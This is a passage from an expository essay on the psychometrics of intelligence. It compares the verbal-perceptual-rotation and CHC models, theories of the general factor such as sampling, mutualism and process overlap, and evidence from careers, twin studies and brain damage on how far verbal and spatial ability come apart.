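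*g* contributes strongly to all three branches, so they are far from independent. But the verbal and perceptual factors correlated less than the fluid and crystallized factors of the rival split, which correlated as highly as .85 and so shared about 72% of their variance. A division just below *g* should separate abilities that differ, and on these tests, dividing them by content did this better than dividing them by how much they rely on learning.

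The comparison was not entirely fair to Horn, since its fluid-crystallized model had only two broad abilities and his had eight. But the verbal-perceptual model also did better within the Comprehensive Ability Battery, which Cattell had helped design around his own theory, so that result is hard to attribute to tests biased against the fluid-crystallized model.

Johnson and Bouchard then fitted the same models to the 60 tests that the Thurstones had given in 1941, and the VPR model again fitted best. With the Dutch psychologist Jan te Nijenhuis, they repeated the comparison on 46 tests taken by 500 Dutch seamen and got the same result, reported in *Replication of the hierarchical visual-perceptual-image rotation model* (2007). The narrower factors differed between batteries. In the Dutch tests, for instance, a speed factor depended mostly on visual material, while its nearest equivalent in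 the Thurstones' tests was verbal fluency.

### Project TALENT

The largest comparison, *Comparing Models of Intelligence in Project TALENT* (Major, Johnson and Deary, 2012), used up-to-date versions of the rival models. Its data came from a survey that tested about one in twenty American high-school students in 1960. Major, Johnson and Deary split about 367,000 of these students by sex and grade into eight samples and fitted every model separately in each. The survey's designers had not built the tests around any theory of intelligence, which removes one common source of bias.

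They ran everything twice, on a broad and a narrow selection of tests. The broad selection had 37 tests, including many that asked for facts about subjects such as literature, law, science and electronics. The narrow selection dropped all of these information tests except vocabulary, leaving 22.

The 37 tests formed six factors: general information, English with some mathematics, more advanced mathematics, spatial reasoning, mechanical and scientific knowledge, and speed. In the CHC model, each factor belongs to a different broad ability, while the VPR model groups spatial reasoning with mechanical knowledge on the perceptual side and English with mathematics on the verbal side.

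These are the results for tenth-grade boys, from Major's thesis:

| Model | RMSEA, 37 tests | CFI, 37 tests | BIC gap, 37 tests | RMSEA, 22 tests | CFI, 22 tests | BIC gap, 22 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPR | .042 | .951 | best | .046 | .962 | best |
| CHC | .045 | .943 | 63 | .048 | .957 | 11 |
| Extended fluid-crystallized | .045 | .943 | 70 | .048 | .957 | 19 |

RMSEA measures how poorly a model fits the data, so lower is better, and by convention a value below .06 is acceptable. CFI has a maximum of 1, and a value of about .95 or higher is acceptable. The BIC penalizes a model for every number it has to estimate, and a difference of 10 between two models usually counts as very strong evidence that one is better. In a sample of nearly 50,000 people, almost any difference in BIC becomes huge, so Major and his co-authors calculated what each difference would be with 500 people.

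The VPR model had the best RMSEA, CFI and BIC in all eight samples and with both sets of tests. It did worse than its rivals on another index, the SRMR, among twelfth-grade girls, scoring .042 on the broad selection of tests against their .037 and .036 (lower is better). All three models fit the data passably, and the VPR model fits slightly but consistently better.

Much of its advantage came from the information tests. Its BIC lead over the CHC model ranged from 37 to 119 with them and from 8 to 34 without them. This makes sense, because the theories differ most on knowledge of machines, as the earlier table shows. The information tests asked students to recall facts, while the spatial tests asked them to solve unfamiliar problems, so on Cattell's principle the two should have fallen into separate groups.

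Whether spatial and mechanical ability belong together is less clear than the fit statistics suggest. Applying Spearman's tetrads to the correlations between factors that Major reports gives a rough check. If spatial reasoning and mechanical knowledge form one branch, and general information and English form another, the product of the two within-branch correlations should be larger than either product of cross-branch correlations. For tenth-grade boys, the within-branch product is .49, against .41 and .29 across branches. For tenth-grade girls it is .47, against .49 and .38, so the two branches don't stand out. The girls' mechanical tests were much less reliable (.43 for electronics, against .76 for boys), which could blur the pattern. Vernon's pairing may also depend on how much time people have spent around engines and tools, which differed a good deal by sex in 1960.

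### Why image rotation stands apart

Vernon's model had one spatial branch, while the VPR model in effect has two. The perceptual branch covers tasks such as comparing figures quickly or working out a visual pattern. The image rotation branch covers turning a shape in the mind. Many perceptual tasks can be solved by describing the figures in words ("two stripes, then three"), but this mostly doesn't work for a well-made rotation item with a mirror image as the wrong answer. The loadings in the previous section are consistent with this difference, since the two rotation tests loaded much less on *g* than paper folding and block design did.

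Rotation has also "repeatedly shown the most robust sex differences among cognitive abilities", with men ahead, according to Johnson and Bouchard. Kitchen Table Math's *math isn't english* (2007), an education blog post, reproduces the passage.

The most unusual evidence comes from removing *g* from the test scores and looking at what remains. *Cognitive abilities independent of IQ correlate with regional brain structure* (Johnson, Jung and colleagues, 2007) describes how Johnson and Bouchard did this with the 42 tests. The remaining scores lay along a dimension with verbal ability at one end and image rotation at the other. People's positions on it formed a bell curve, and those who were strong in one ability for their level of *g* tended to be weak in the other.

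Giving 42 tests to every volunteer was impractical, so the researchers used a shortcut based on the Wechsler scale. They subtracted each person's vocabulary score from their block design score, divided the result by IQ and multiplied by 100. This measure correlates about .7 with the full dimension. The volunteer with the highest IQ, 155, scored -1.3, and one with an IQ of 90 scored -1.1, so two people far apart in general ability had nearly the same slight lean towards words.

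In the six-test example, people who are good with words tend to be better than average with shapes, because verbal and spatial tests have a correlation of .36. The example therefore doesn't support a trade-off between the two skills, even though a negative number appears when the correlations are split into a general factor and a verbal-against-spatial contrast. The general factor contributes .50 to every correlation. Subtracting it reduces the .64 between two verbal tests to .14, and the .36 between a verbal and a spatial test to -.14. The negative value means only that a verbal and a spatial test have less in common than the average pair of tests.

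Johnson and Bouchard offer a biological interpretation, linking verbal ability to the left hemisphere's step-by-step processing and perceptual and rotation abilities to the right hemisphere. They speculate that some genes may strengthen one hemisphere at the other's expense. That would be a real trade-off, but showing it would require evidence from brains and families, which factor analysis can't provide.

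Johnson, Jung and colleagues also suggest why rotation ability can be hard to detect from test scores. They compare specific abilities to tools and general intelligence to the person using them. Someone with high *g* and poor rotation ability may find another way to solve a rotation problem and score as well as someone with lower *g* who sees the answer directly. If so, a factor analysis of total scores will understate how different their minds are.

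Project TALENT had one test of rotating flat shapes and one of folding a flat figure into a solid, and no separate rotation factor appeared. Its results support a perceptual branch, but the case for a separate rotation branch depends on the three earlier analyses.

### The case for CHC

A defender of the CHC model can say that it was not tested fairly, because a model's fit depends on the tests in the battery. To identify a broad ability, a researcher needs at least two narrower factors beneath it, and Project TALENT offered only one for each. The CHC model in that comparison was therefore just six factors under *g*, without the broad abilities. The battery also had no tests of long-term retrieval or reaction speed. Neither losing model, as fitted, had a fluid reasoning factor, although fluid reasoning is central to both theories, and the one matrix-style test counted as visualization in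 both models.

The VPR model was also less constrained. Its narrower factors depend on which tests are in the battery, so Major and his co-authors could let English and mathematics tests share a factor and let a few verbal tests load on mathematics. CHC theory ruled out both. Their first version gave the verbal factor a negative variance, which is impossible, so they moved general information to its own branch. Major accepts that the result depends on a handful of these cross-loadings, and that CHC supporters might find a version of their model that fits better.

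VPR theory treats the range from verbal to rotation ability as continuous, so a factor can appear anywhere along it if a study includes the right tests. The theory does rule out a factor that combines verbal and rotation tests but omits the tests between them. Still, it rules out much less than a theory that names its ten factors in advance, which makes it harder to disprove. Spearman's theory had the same problem when any awkward result could count as overlap. Wendy Johnson also co-wrote all four comparisons, so a test by researchers with no stake in either model would be stronger evidence than a fifth from the same group.

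Some of these objections have answers. Major argues that if English and mathematics belonged to separate broad abilities, a model that kept them apart should have fit at least as well, however few tests each had. Many of the studies that favour CHC used batteries built on CHC principles and compared CHC with no other model. Another problem with CHC is that it describes fluid reasoning and *g* in nearly the same way, and several studies can't distinguish the two statistically. On the evidence so far, content seems the better basis for the first division below *g*. The number of branches at that level is still an open question, and the answer may depend on how finely one tests.

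The heated dispute between the two models matters less than it might seem for whether a verbal score can stand in for a spatial one. Both models include *g*, which is why the two scores correlate. Both also include at least one spatial factor distinct from anything verbal, which is why the correlation is well short of perfect.

### Where matrix reasoning belongs

The models do give different answers about the test that people most often use as the "nonverbal" one.

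| Model | Vocabulary | Knowledge of machines | Matrix reasoning | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended fluid-crystallized | Crystallized | Crystallized | Fluid | Visual processing |
| CHC | Acquired knowledge | Specialized knowledge | Fluid reasoning | Visual processing |
| VPR | Verbal | Perceptual | Perceptual | Image rotation |

James and Alan Kaufman, psychologists who design intelligence tests, take the fluid view in a commentary printed alongside Johnson and Gottesman's. They say the Wechsler scale gained a proper measure of fluid ability in 1997, when Matrix Reasoning was added. In the VPR model, matrix problems are mainly visual. In the Dutch battery, the factor most closely tied to the perceptual branch consisted mostly of matrix tests. For tenth-grade boys in Project TALENT, the matrix-style test loaded .58 on the spatial reasoning factor and .17 on the English factor.

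Neither answer holds for every test battery. In the Hawaii Battery, Raven's matrices grouped with vocabulary (see the previous section). Matrix problems will group with whichever other tests in a battery share their visual material or their demand for reasoning. But both the CHC and VPR models put matrices and mental rotation in different branches, so under either model it is ordinary for someone to have an excellent matrix score and only an average rotation score. The models differ on whether that person is good at reasoning in general or at reasoning about things they can see. Only verbal reasoning problems with easy words and hard logic could distinguish these possibilities.

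## The view that the general factor is not an ability

The VPR and CHC models both put *g* above the verbal and spatial branches, but neither explains what *g* is. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that when all the correlations among tests are positive, algebra guarantees a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Finding *g* therefore adds nothing to the pattern of positive correlations, called the positive manifold, which still needs an explanation.

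Correlations across people also reveal little about any one mind. Kovacs and Conway give the example of an imaginary test-taker called John. His good vocabulary makes it likely that he is good at mental rotation too, but it doesn't show that he used the same ability on both tests. At least three theories explain the correlations without assuming a shared ability.

### Tests that share small processes

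The oldest of them came from the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who used dice to argue against Spearman. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) treated dice totals as test scores. If someone throws a handful of dice, leaves some on the table and rethrows the rest, the two totals correlate because they share some dice.

Thomson designed ten "tests" that used 145 dice between them. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. He and his students then threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The scores passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor, though Thomson knew they contained none. He calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys to begin to distinguish his correlations from those produced by a true general factor. He added that general ability might still be real,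 since the mathematics didn't settle the question.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand. In later versions, Thomson left them to chance. He supposed that the mind contains a great many small causes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are 100 independent processes of equal importance, and two tests each draw on a random half. Each of the first test's 50 processes has an even chance of being in the second test, so the expected overlap is 25. A test score is the sum of its 50 processes. If each process contributes one unit of variance, each score has 50 units, of which the two tests share 25. The expected correlation is therefore 25/√(50 × 50) = .50, about the average for real mental tests. The overlap varies by chance, but for most pairs of tests it will be between 20 and 30, which gives correlations between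 .40 and .60.

If one test draws on 80 of the processes and another on 20, the expected overlap is 16 and the correlation is 16/√(80 × 20) = .40. In general, the expected correlation is the product of the square roots of the two tests' shares of the processes. The square root of a test's share acts exactly like a loading on *g*, so Spearman's tetrad equation holds on average.

Verbal and spatial factors appear if the two kinds of test draw on different pools of processes that partly overlap. The correlations among the first section's six tests, .64 within a kind and .36 across kinds, would arise if the verbal and spatial pools had 100 processes each, with 56 in both, and each test drew a random 64 from its own pool. Only about four of the shared processes would turn up in all six tests, and adding more tests would soon reduce that to none. A factor analysis would still produce a *g* that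 explains 36% of the variance.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended *g*, raised three objections. First, some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, although they presumably use few processes. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage can impair one ability and spare others, whereas losing randomly scattered bonds should impair everything a little. These objections are strong against Thomson's picture of a mind without much structure, but weaker against a version with separate pools of bonds, where damage to the verbal pool would mostly impair verbal skills.

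### Abilities that help each other grow

In a sampling theory, tests correlate because each one measures several small processes at once, so a researcher who could measure each process alone would find no correlations between them. Under mutualism, the processes come to correlate as a child grows up. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child develop better strategies, which make memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, adapted the idea from equations that biologists use for species living in the same lake.

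The growth of each process *i* follows this equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the process and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The first term describes how the process would grow on its own. It grows slowly at first, speeds up at a rate set by aᵢ, and stops when it reaches Kᵢ, a ceiling that depends on limited resources such as the size and speed of the neural system involved. The second term adds up the help from every other process *j*, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that *j* gives to *i*. This help increases with the levels of both *j* and *i*, so a process that has barely started to develop gains little.

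Setting the growth to zero gives the adult level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus a fraction of the level of each of the others. Suppose verbal and spatial ability help each other with a strength of .25, and two people both have a spatial ceiling of 8, but one has a verbal ceiling of 12 and the other has one of 8. The first person's spatial ability settles at 11.7 and the second's at 10.7, only because their verbal abilities differ. If ceilings vary independently and equally across people, adult verbal and spatial ability will correlate at .47.

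With more processes, the links can be much weaker. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, drew every ceiling independently and set every link to .05. The adult levels correlated at about .5, and a model with a single factor fit them well. When they set the links to zero, the correlations disappeared. When they set the links to .08 within groups of four processes and .02 between groups, they got four correlated group factors with a general factor above them. The positive manifold also remained when up to a fifth of the links were negative.

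Nothing in the simulation corresponds to *g*. One simulated person may do well overall because of an exceptional memory ceiling, another because of an exceptional language ceiling, and a third because no ceiling is especially low. The psychologist Nancy Bayley found in 1949 that test scores in the first three years of life barely predict intelligence at 18, and the model explains why. Starting levels and growth rates affect a young child's scores, but the equation for the adult level contains neither.

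The best direct evidence comes from following people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested nearly 800 people aged 14 to 25, most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and people who were better at matrix reasoning gained more vocabulary. Jensen's account of how people infer the meanings of words and Cattell's idea that fluid ability turns into knowledge explain why better reasoners gained more vocabulary, but not why people with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning. The mutualism model fit the data better than a model based on *g* and one based on Cattell's theory.

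Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Their simulations showed that if a rival model had been true, data like theirs would almost certainly have favoured it. Both studies were observational, so something else, such as a good school, might raise one skill and then the other. Matrix tests mainly measure reasoning, so neither study shows that verbal and spatial ability help each other grow.

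Kovacs and Conway doubt that learning in one area helps much in a very different one. They think mutualism explains why related skills form a cluster, such as verbal ability, better than it explains why the clusters correlate with each other.

### Executive processes as a bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's own theory resembles Thomson's, except that some processes matter far more than others. They propose that people use executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, suppress distractions and switch between rules, in tests of all kinds, but use processes specific to words or shapes only in verbal or spatial tests.

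Much of their evidence comes from memory tests. In a simple span test, people repeat a list of words. In a complex span test, they read sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each, so they must remember the words while they read. The verbal and spatial versions of the complex test correlate more strongly with each other than the verbal and spatial versions of the simple test do, because the complex test depends more on executive processes. In another experiment, the neuroscientist John Duncan had people watch two streams of letters and digits and switch sides when a cue appeared. People with a fluid IQ below 85 nearly always missed the cue, and people above 100 almost never did. Those who missed it could still recite the instruction afterwards.

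The theory calculates a person's probability of answering a test item correctly. For each kind of process the item needs, the formula first adds up the person's relevant strengths, compares the total with the item's difficulty and converts the result into a probability of coping. It then multiplies these probabilities. Someone can make up for a weak verbal process with a strong verbal one, but verbal skill can't make up for a lapse of attention. A person with a 90% chance of coping with the verbal part of an item and a 30% chance of coping with the executive part will answer correctly 27% of the time.

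This predicts that *g* will be weaker in more able groups, as the studies of ability differentiation found. Suppose a verbal item and a spatial item share an executive part, and each also has a specific part. People's chances on the three parts vary independently, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and an average of 70% on the specific parts. In a group that averages only 30% on the executive part, the chances of solving the two items correlate .81. In a group that averages 80%, they correlate .43. The less able group fails both items mostly because of the executive part, while the abler group's failures depend more on the specific parts, which differ between the items.

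The theory includes several executive processes, and no single one is involved in every item of every test, so they are not simply *g* under another name. Kovacs and Conway compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which usefully summarizes income, education and occupation but doesn't cause any of them. They treat verbal and spatial ability, but not *g*, as real abilities that produce test scores, which is nearly the reverse of Spearman's original theory.

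### How defenders of *g* reply

One reply is that these theories break *g* into pieces without removing it. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that if any of Thomson's bonds can contribute to any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed general intelligence and divided it up. Tredoux also argues that hard problems need steps in the right order, which bonds working independently in parallel couldn't organize. Another reply makes a similar claim about executive processes in its title, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

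The point about order is a fair criticism of Thomson, who never explained how the bonds would work together. The charge of merely renaming *g* is weaker. If *g* is one thing, two people with the same amount of it have the same general ability. If it is the total of 56 independent processes, two people with the same total may have few strengths in common, and an injury or a course of training could change one process without the others. Thomson complained that readers took him to mean only that *g* was composite, when he meant that its causes were a hopeless tangle.

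Another defence holds that the general factor is a common cause of test performance but not an ability. Jensen wrote that *g* is not a mental process, and suggested that it reflects something that affects every process, such as the speed of mental operations. On this view, John uses different abilities for vocabulary and rotation, but the same feature of his brain affects both. Kovacs and Conway reply that the quality of the brain's white matter, one of the most promising candidates for this common cause, explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*. Several common causes could still act together, but a theory of that kind would be hard to distinguish from its rivals.

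Finding *g* in test scores doesn't favor either side. Kovacs reports that a higher-order model with *g* at the top fits data simulated from process overlap theory, even though the simulation includes no single general ability. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found a modern version of Thomson's model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. So one round of testing, however large, can't settle the matter. Researchers can still use *g* to predict grades or job performance, as van der Maas and colleagues accept, because an index can predict well without being a cause.

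### Evidence that could decide

Growth data are the most promising way to test mutualism. The theory predicts that abilities correlate weakly in infancy and more strongly later, so a strong *g* in infancy would be a serious problem for it. A study of babies aged 7 and 12 months found much lower correlations than older children show. However, tests for babies are very different from tests for older children, so some of the difference may come from the tests.

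Training studies do not easily settle whether *g* is a single ability. Practice that improved such an ability should raise scores on every test, but when training fails to transfer, a defender can say that it improved only the specific part of the trained task. Mutualism also predicts little transfer. In the 16-process simulation, raising one process's ceiling by a standard deviation raises that process by .84 of a standard deviation and each of the others by only .14, though the correlation of .5 would suggest about .43. Gains from training that raises a skill without raising its ceiling would fade completely. Evidence that children's gains in one area never carry over to others would count against mutualism.

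Genetic correlations, which measure how far the same genetic differences affect two abilities, have a similar weakness as evidence of a common cause. Under mutualism, a gene that raises only the verbal ceiling will also raise adult spatial ability a little, through the links. Even if the 16 ceilings had entirely separate genetic influences, the genetic correlations between adult abilities would be about .5. The useful comparison is again with very young children, before the links have had time to act.

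One genetic finding slightly favours a common cause. The tests with the highest *g* loadings tend to be the most heritable, and van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this only by letting the genetic influences on different ceilings correlate. The correlations they needed were below .1, far too small to produce the positive manifold alone.

Process overlap theory predicts that verbal and spatial working-memory tests correlate more strongly among people below average than among those above it, and that this difference is smaller for simple memory tests. It also predicts that a test's *g* loading depends on how much the test uses particular frontal and parietal brain regions, whereas Thomson's theory ties the loading to the total amount of brain activity.

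Van der Maas and colleagues say that a single measurable variable that correlated perfectly with *g* would most clearly refute their model. Nobody has found one in more than a century of searching, which makes a single general ability look less likely than some mixture of overlapping processes, abilities that strengthen one another, and a few shared biological influences.

All of these explanations depend on facts about people. Mutualism requires a childhood in which skills develop together, and process overlap theory requires a limited capacity for attention that many tasks must share. An AI system that learns from text and has a different kind of memory may meet neither condition. Verbal and spatial skills could then be unrelated across AI systems, or they could correlate for some other reason. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) suggests that they could correlate because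 developers train their models on much the same data and because later models tend to be better at everything. A general factor in AI scores might therefore need a different explanation from the human one.

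## How far verbal and spatial ability come apart in people

All the accounts so far allow for some gap between verbal and spatial ability. Defenders of *g* tend to treat it as minor, while Vernon's successors treat it as a main division of the mind. Project TALENT, an American survey from 1960, gives a good first measurement. Humphreys, Lubinski and Yao (1993), in *Utility of Predicting Group Membership and the Role of Spatial Visualization*, combined its tests into verbal, spatial and mathematical scores. Among about 80,000 twelfth-graders, verbal and spatial scores correlated .60 in boys and .62 in girls, while verbal and mathematical scores correlated .79 and .76. Each score had a reliability of about .90, so the correlation between the underlying verbal and spatial abilities would be nearer .67. At that correlation, each ability explains a little under half of the variance in the other.

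If verbal and spatial scores follow the bell curve and correlate .60, fewer than one in five people in the top 1% for spatial ability are also in the top 1% for verbal ability.

### Careers

Humphreys and colleagues made two selection scores from the survey. One combined verbal and mathematical tests, much as the SAT, the American college admission test, did. The other combined spatial and mathematical tests. They picked the top 20% on each. About three fifths of the students who made either list made both, and the rest divided almost evenly between those who made only the verbal list and those who made only the spatial one. Project TALENT's staff contacted the students again 11 years after high school. These are the estimated outcomes for men, in percent:

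| | Both lists | Spatial list only | Verbal list only | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College major in physical science, engineering, mathematics or computing | 39 | 37 | 16 | 24 |
| College major in humanities or social science | 28 | 16 | 43 | 27 |
| Working in physical science or engineering | 15 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Working in a skilled trade or similar manual job | 14 | 28 | 12 | 39 |
| Doctorate, including law and medicine | 11 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
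| No degree beyond high school | 26 | 50 | 27 | 53 |

The men on the spatial list had somewhat lower mathematics scores than the men on the verbal list, but those who went to college were more than twice as likely to major in physical science or engineering. This is probably not because a gift for words draws people towards the humanities, since the men on both lists were slightly better with words than the men on the verbal list alone, and 39% of them majored in physical science or engineering. They differed from the men on the verbal list alone mainly in their spatial scores, and to a lesser extent in their mathematics scores. Few women chose these majors in 1960s America, but the pattern was the same, with 8% from the spatial list and 2% from the verbal list.

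The last row of the table is the more troubling one, because men on the spatial list averaged at the 88th percentile in mathematics, yet half of them never got a degree, about the same share as among men in general. They came from slightly poorer families than the men on the verbal list, took fewer academic courses, and had weaker grades in English, history and languages. Humphreys and colleagues conclude that engineering and physical science lose talented people because colleges select students for verbal and mathematical ability. That is plausible, although the survey can't show how those men would have done if colleges had admitted them.

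*Spatial Ability for STEM Domains* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2009) compares results from the same 400,000 students with findings from before 1957 and with more recent test data. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts* (Lubinski and Kell, 2018) summarizes the outcome for nine fields of study. Graduates in engineering, physical science, and mathematics or computing had higher spatial than verbal scores, on average, at every level from bachelor's degree to doctorate. In the other six fields, from education to biology, verbal scores were higher, except among graduates with bachelor's degrees in business. According to the magazine Kappan, the gap for education students is about half a standard deviation.

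STEM graduates also had higher general ability, so their spatial tilt came on top of high *g*. Lubinski and Kell also describe 563 people whom a talent search had identified by age 13. By 48, some had published in the sciences or the humanities, or held patents. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variance between these groups, and spatial scores accounted for another 7.5%. But everyone in the sample was exceptionally able, which makes specific abilities look more important than they would in an ordinary school.

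The meaning of "spatial" in Project TALENT is also a problem. The spatial score used by Humphreys and colleagues included a test of gears, pulleys and springs and a matrix-style test of abstract reasoning, which together made up 45% of the available points. A teenage boy who liked engines would have scored higher on the first test, and might well have become an engineer because of the same interest. Some of the effect on careers is therefore probably due to mechanical knowledge and interest, which Vernon grouped with spatial ability and Cattell did not.

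Most of this evidence concerns which field people enter, but *Cross-disciplinary impact of spatial visualization ability on study success in higher education* examines how well they do once there. The study tested about 1,350 first-year students in civil engineering, chemistry, biology and social science at eight German universities, at the beginning and end of a semester. Spatial ability predicted what students knew at the end, even after allowing for school grades and reasoning ability. This makes it hard to attribute the whole career effect to general reasoning or to conditions specific to 1960.

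### Genes

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike on some trait, genes are the likely reason. In *Spatial ability or spatial abilities?*, Rimfeld, Shakeshaft and colleagues gave ten spatial tests, presented as online games, to 1,367 pairs of British twins aged 19 to 21. Combined spatial scores correlated .77 between identical twins and .41 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives .72 as a rough estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. The study's full model gave .69.

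High heritability alone doesn't show that spatial ability is separate, since it could come entirely from genes that affect *g*. So Rimfeld and colleagues divided up the genetic variance in spatial scores. Vocabulary scores accounted for 24% of it and a matrix test for a further 33%, leaving 43% unexplained by either. They entered vocabulary first, so its 24% includes all the genetic variance it shares with spatial ability, even the part due to *g*. Even so, 24% corresponds to a genetic correlation of only about .49 between the two.

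One vocabulary test and one matrix test are a narrow measure of general ability, which may inflate the share of spatial ability that general ability doesn't explain. But when Rimfeld and colleagues used a broader measure from ages 7 to 16, that share rose to 59%, perhaps because those tests were further in time from the spatial ones. In *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence*, Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues (2020) added six tests of map reading and wayfinding in a virtual town, and studied 2,660 twins. Their general spatial factor was 84% heritable, and 45% of its genetic variance was independent of *g*. Most of these twins were also in the first study, so the second extends its findings but doesn't independently confirm them.

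Both studies also found that spatial skills are closely related to one another. In the first study, the genetic correlations between the ten tests ranged from .73 to .97, and there was no sign that mental rotation is a separate ability. This fits poorly with the VPR model, which has a separate branch for image rotation and would predict that rotation shares less with paper folding and mechanical reasoning than it did here.

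The same data also give some reason to doubt that verbal and spatial ability are separate. In their supplement, Rimfeld and colleagues report that a spatial factor correlated .79 with a factor made from vocabulary and matrices. A model with a single factor for all twelve tests fit almost as well as one with two. Trzaskowski, Shakeshaft and Plomin (2013), in *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities*, note that genetic correlations between diverse verbal and nonverbal tests are above .50 in twin studies. They tested for this overlap using DNA from 2,500 unrelated people, which avoids the assumptions of the twin method, and concluded that many of the same genes influence different cognitive abilities.

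The largest DNA study, *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021), used seven tests, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. On average, a genetic general factor explained 58% of the genetic variance in a test, with a range of 9% to 95%. The study therefore shows that genes have many specific effects, but not that these effects divide between verbal and spatial ability, because none of the seven was a vocabulary or rotation test. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) have since separated the genetics of reaction time, fluid reasoning and crystallized knowledge, which is Cattell's division and also leaves out spatial ability.

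The twin figures suggest that roughly half of the genetic influence on spatial ability is specific to it, and the rest is shared with other abilities. Neither "a small residue" nor "separate abilities" seems an accurate description of that.

### When one ability fails

Correlations describe groups, but a single patient can show that one ability doesn't require another. Williams syndrome is the best-known case of good language with poor spatial skill. People with it are missing about two dozen genes from one copy of chromosome 7. Many speak fluently with a rich vocabulary, but when copying a pattern with coloured blocks, they may pick the right blocks and arrange them wrongly. In 2010, the psychologists Carolyn Mervis and Angela John reported on 120 children with the syndrome. The children's average scores were in the 70s for both verbal ability and nonverbal reasoning, but in the 50s for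 spatial ability.

The children did about as well on nonverbal reasoning puzzles made of pictures as on words, and much worse at construction. Their weakness seems to be in handling space rather than in reasoning without words, which agrees with the evidence that matrix tests are only partly spatial.

Language is also impaired in Williams syndrome, although early accounts described it as intact. Children with the syndrome start talking late and score below average for their age. They have particular trouble with words for relations, such as those for position, so the spatial weakness affects their language too. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith objected to treating the syndrome as a normal mind with one part missing. In 1999 she and her colleagues found that infants with Williams syndrome were no better with words than infants with Down syndrome, although adults with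 Williams syndrome are clearly better than adults with Down syndrome. The profile emerges over years of development, so an adult's scores are a poor guide to the early effects of the missing genes.

In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described Christopher, an Englishman who could read and converse, to varying degrees, in more than fifteen languages but couldn't live independently. At 13 his verbal IQ was 89 and his performance IQ was 42. As an adult he scored 121 on a test of English vocabulary and about 75 on Raven's matrices. When Smith, Tsimpli and their colleagues later taught him British Sign Language, he kept pace with able students on much of it but struggled with the constructions that use the space in front of the signer to show where things are.

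Christopher's gift covered only part of language. He learned words and word endings extraordinarily fast, but he tended to use English word order in foreign languages, and he translated word by word without noticing when the result made no sense. He therefore shows that someone can acquire a very large vocabulary despite poor reasoning, contrary to Jensen's account of how people learn words. But he is a single case, and Jensen's account was about what usually happens.

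Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, shows the opposite pattern. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with large left-hemisphere injuries who could no longer use grammar. Given "the lion killed the man", they couldn't reliably tell who had died. Yet they could solve subtraction and division problems where the order of the numbers matters, such as 59 - 13 and 13 - 59, and problems with brackets. In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal found that a man with equally severe aphasia could still work out causes and effects and what another person falsely believed.

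All three men had grown up with language. They may have needed it to learn arithmetic at school, and kept the skill after losing language. The cases show that an adult can calculate without grammar, but not whether a child could learn to calculate without it.

### Language against reasoning

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) make the fullest argument from such cases in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought*, which combines evidence from the patients with two decades of brain scanning. Researchers in Fedorenko's laboratory first scan each volunteer reading sentences and then strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, make up that person's language network. The researchers then scan the volunteers during other tasks. The network responds to speech as well as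 print, but hardly at all to arithmetic, music or tasks that demand self-control.

Difficult problems of many kinds engage a different set of frontal and parietal areas, which neuroscientists call the multiple-demand network. In 2009, Martin Monti, Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson tested the division between language areas and other areas by asking people whether one sentence followed from another. When the answer depended on grammar (whether "X gave Y to Z" means the same as "Z was given Y by X"), language areas were more active. When it depended on logical words such as "if" and "not", other areas were more active, even though the problem was still posed in words.

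Critics have challenged this on several grounds. Linda Drijvers, Steven Small and Jeremy Skipper argued in 2025 that language is spread widely through the brain, and that comparing responses to sentences and nonsense identifies only the part that responds the same way every time. Real conversation also involves gesture, tone of voice and knowledge of the situation. Juliana Baldo and her colleagues found that people with aphasia often did poorly on the Raven problems that require combining several relations, and that the damage responsible was partly in the left temporal lobe. They suspect that people talk themselves through such problems.

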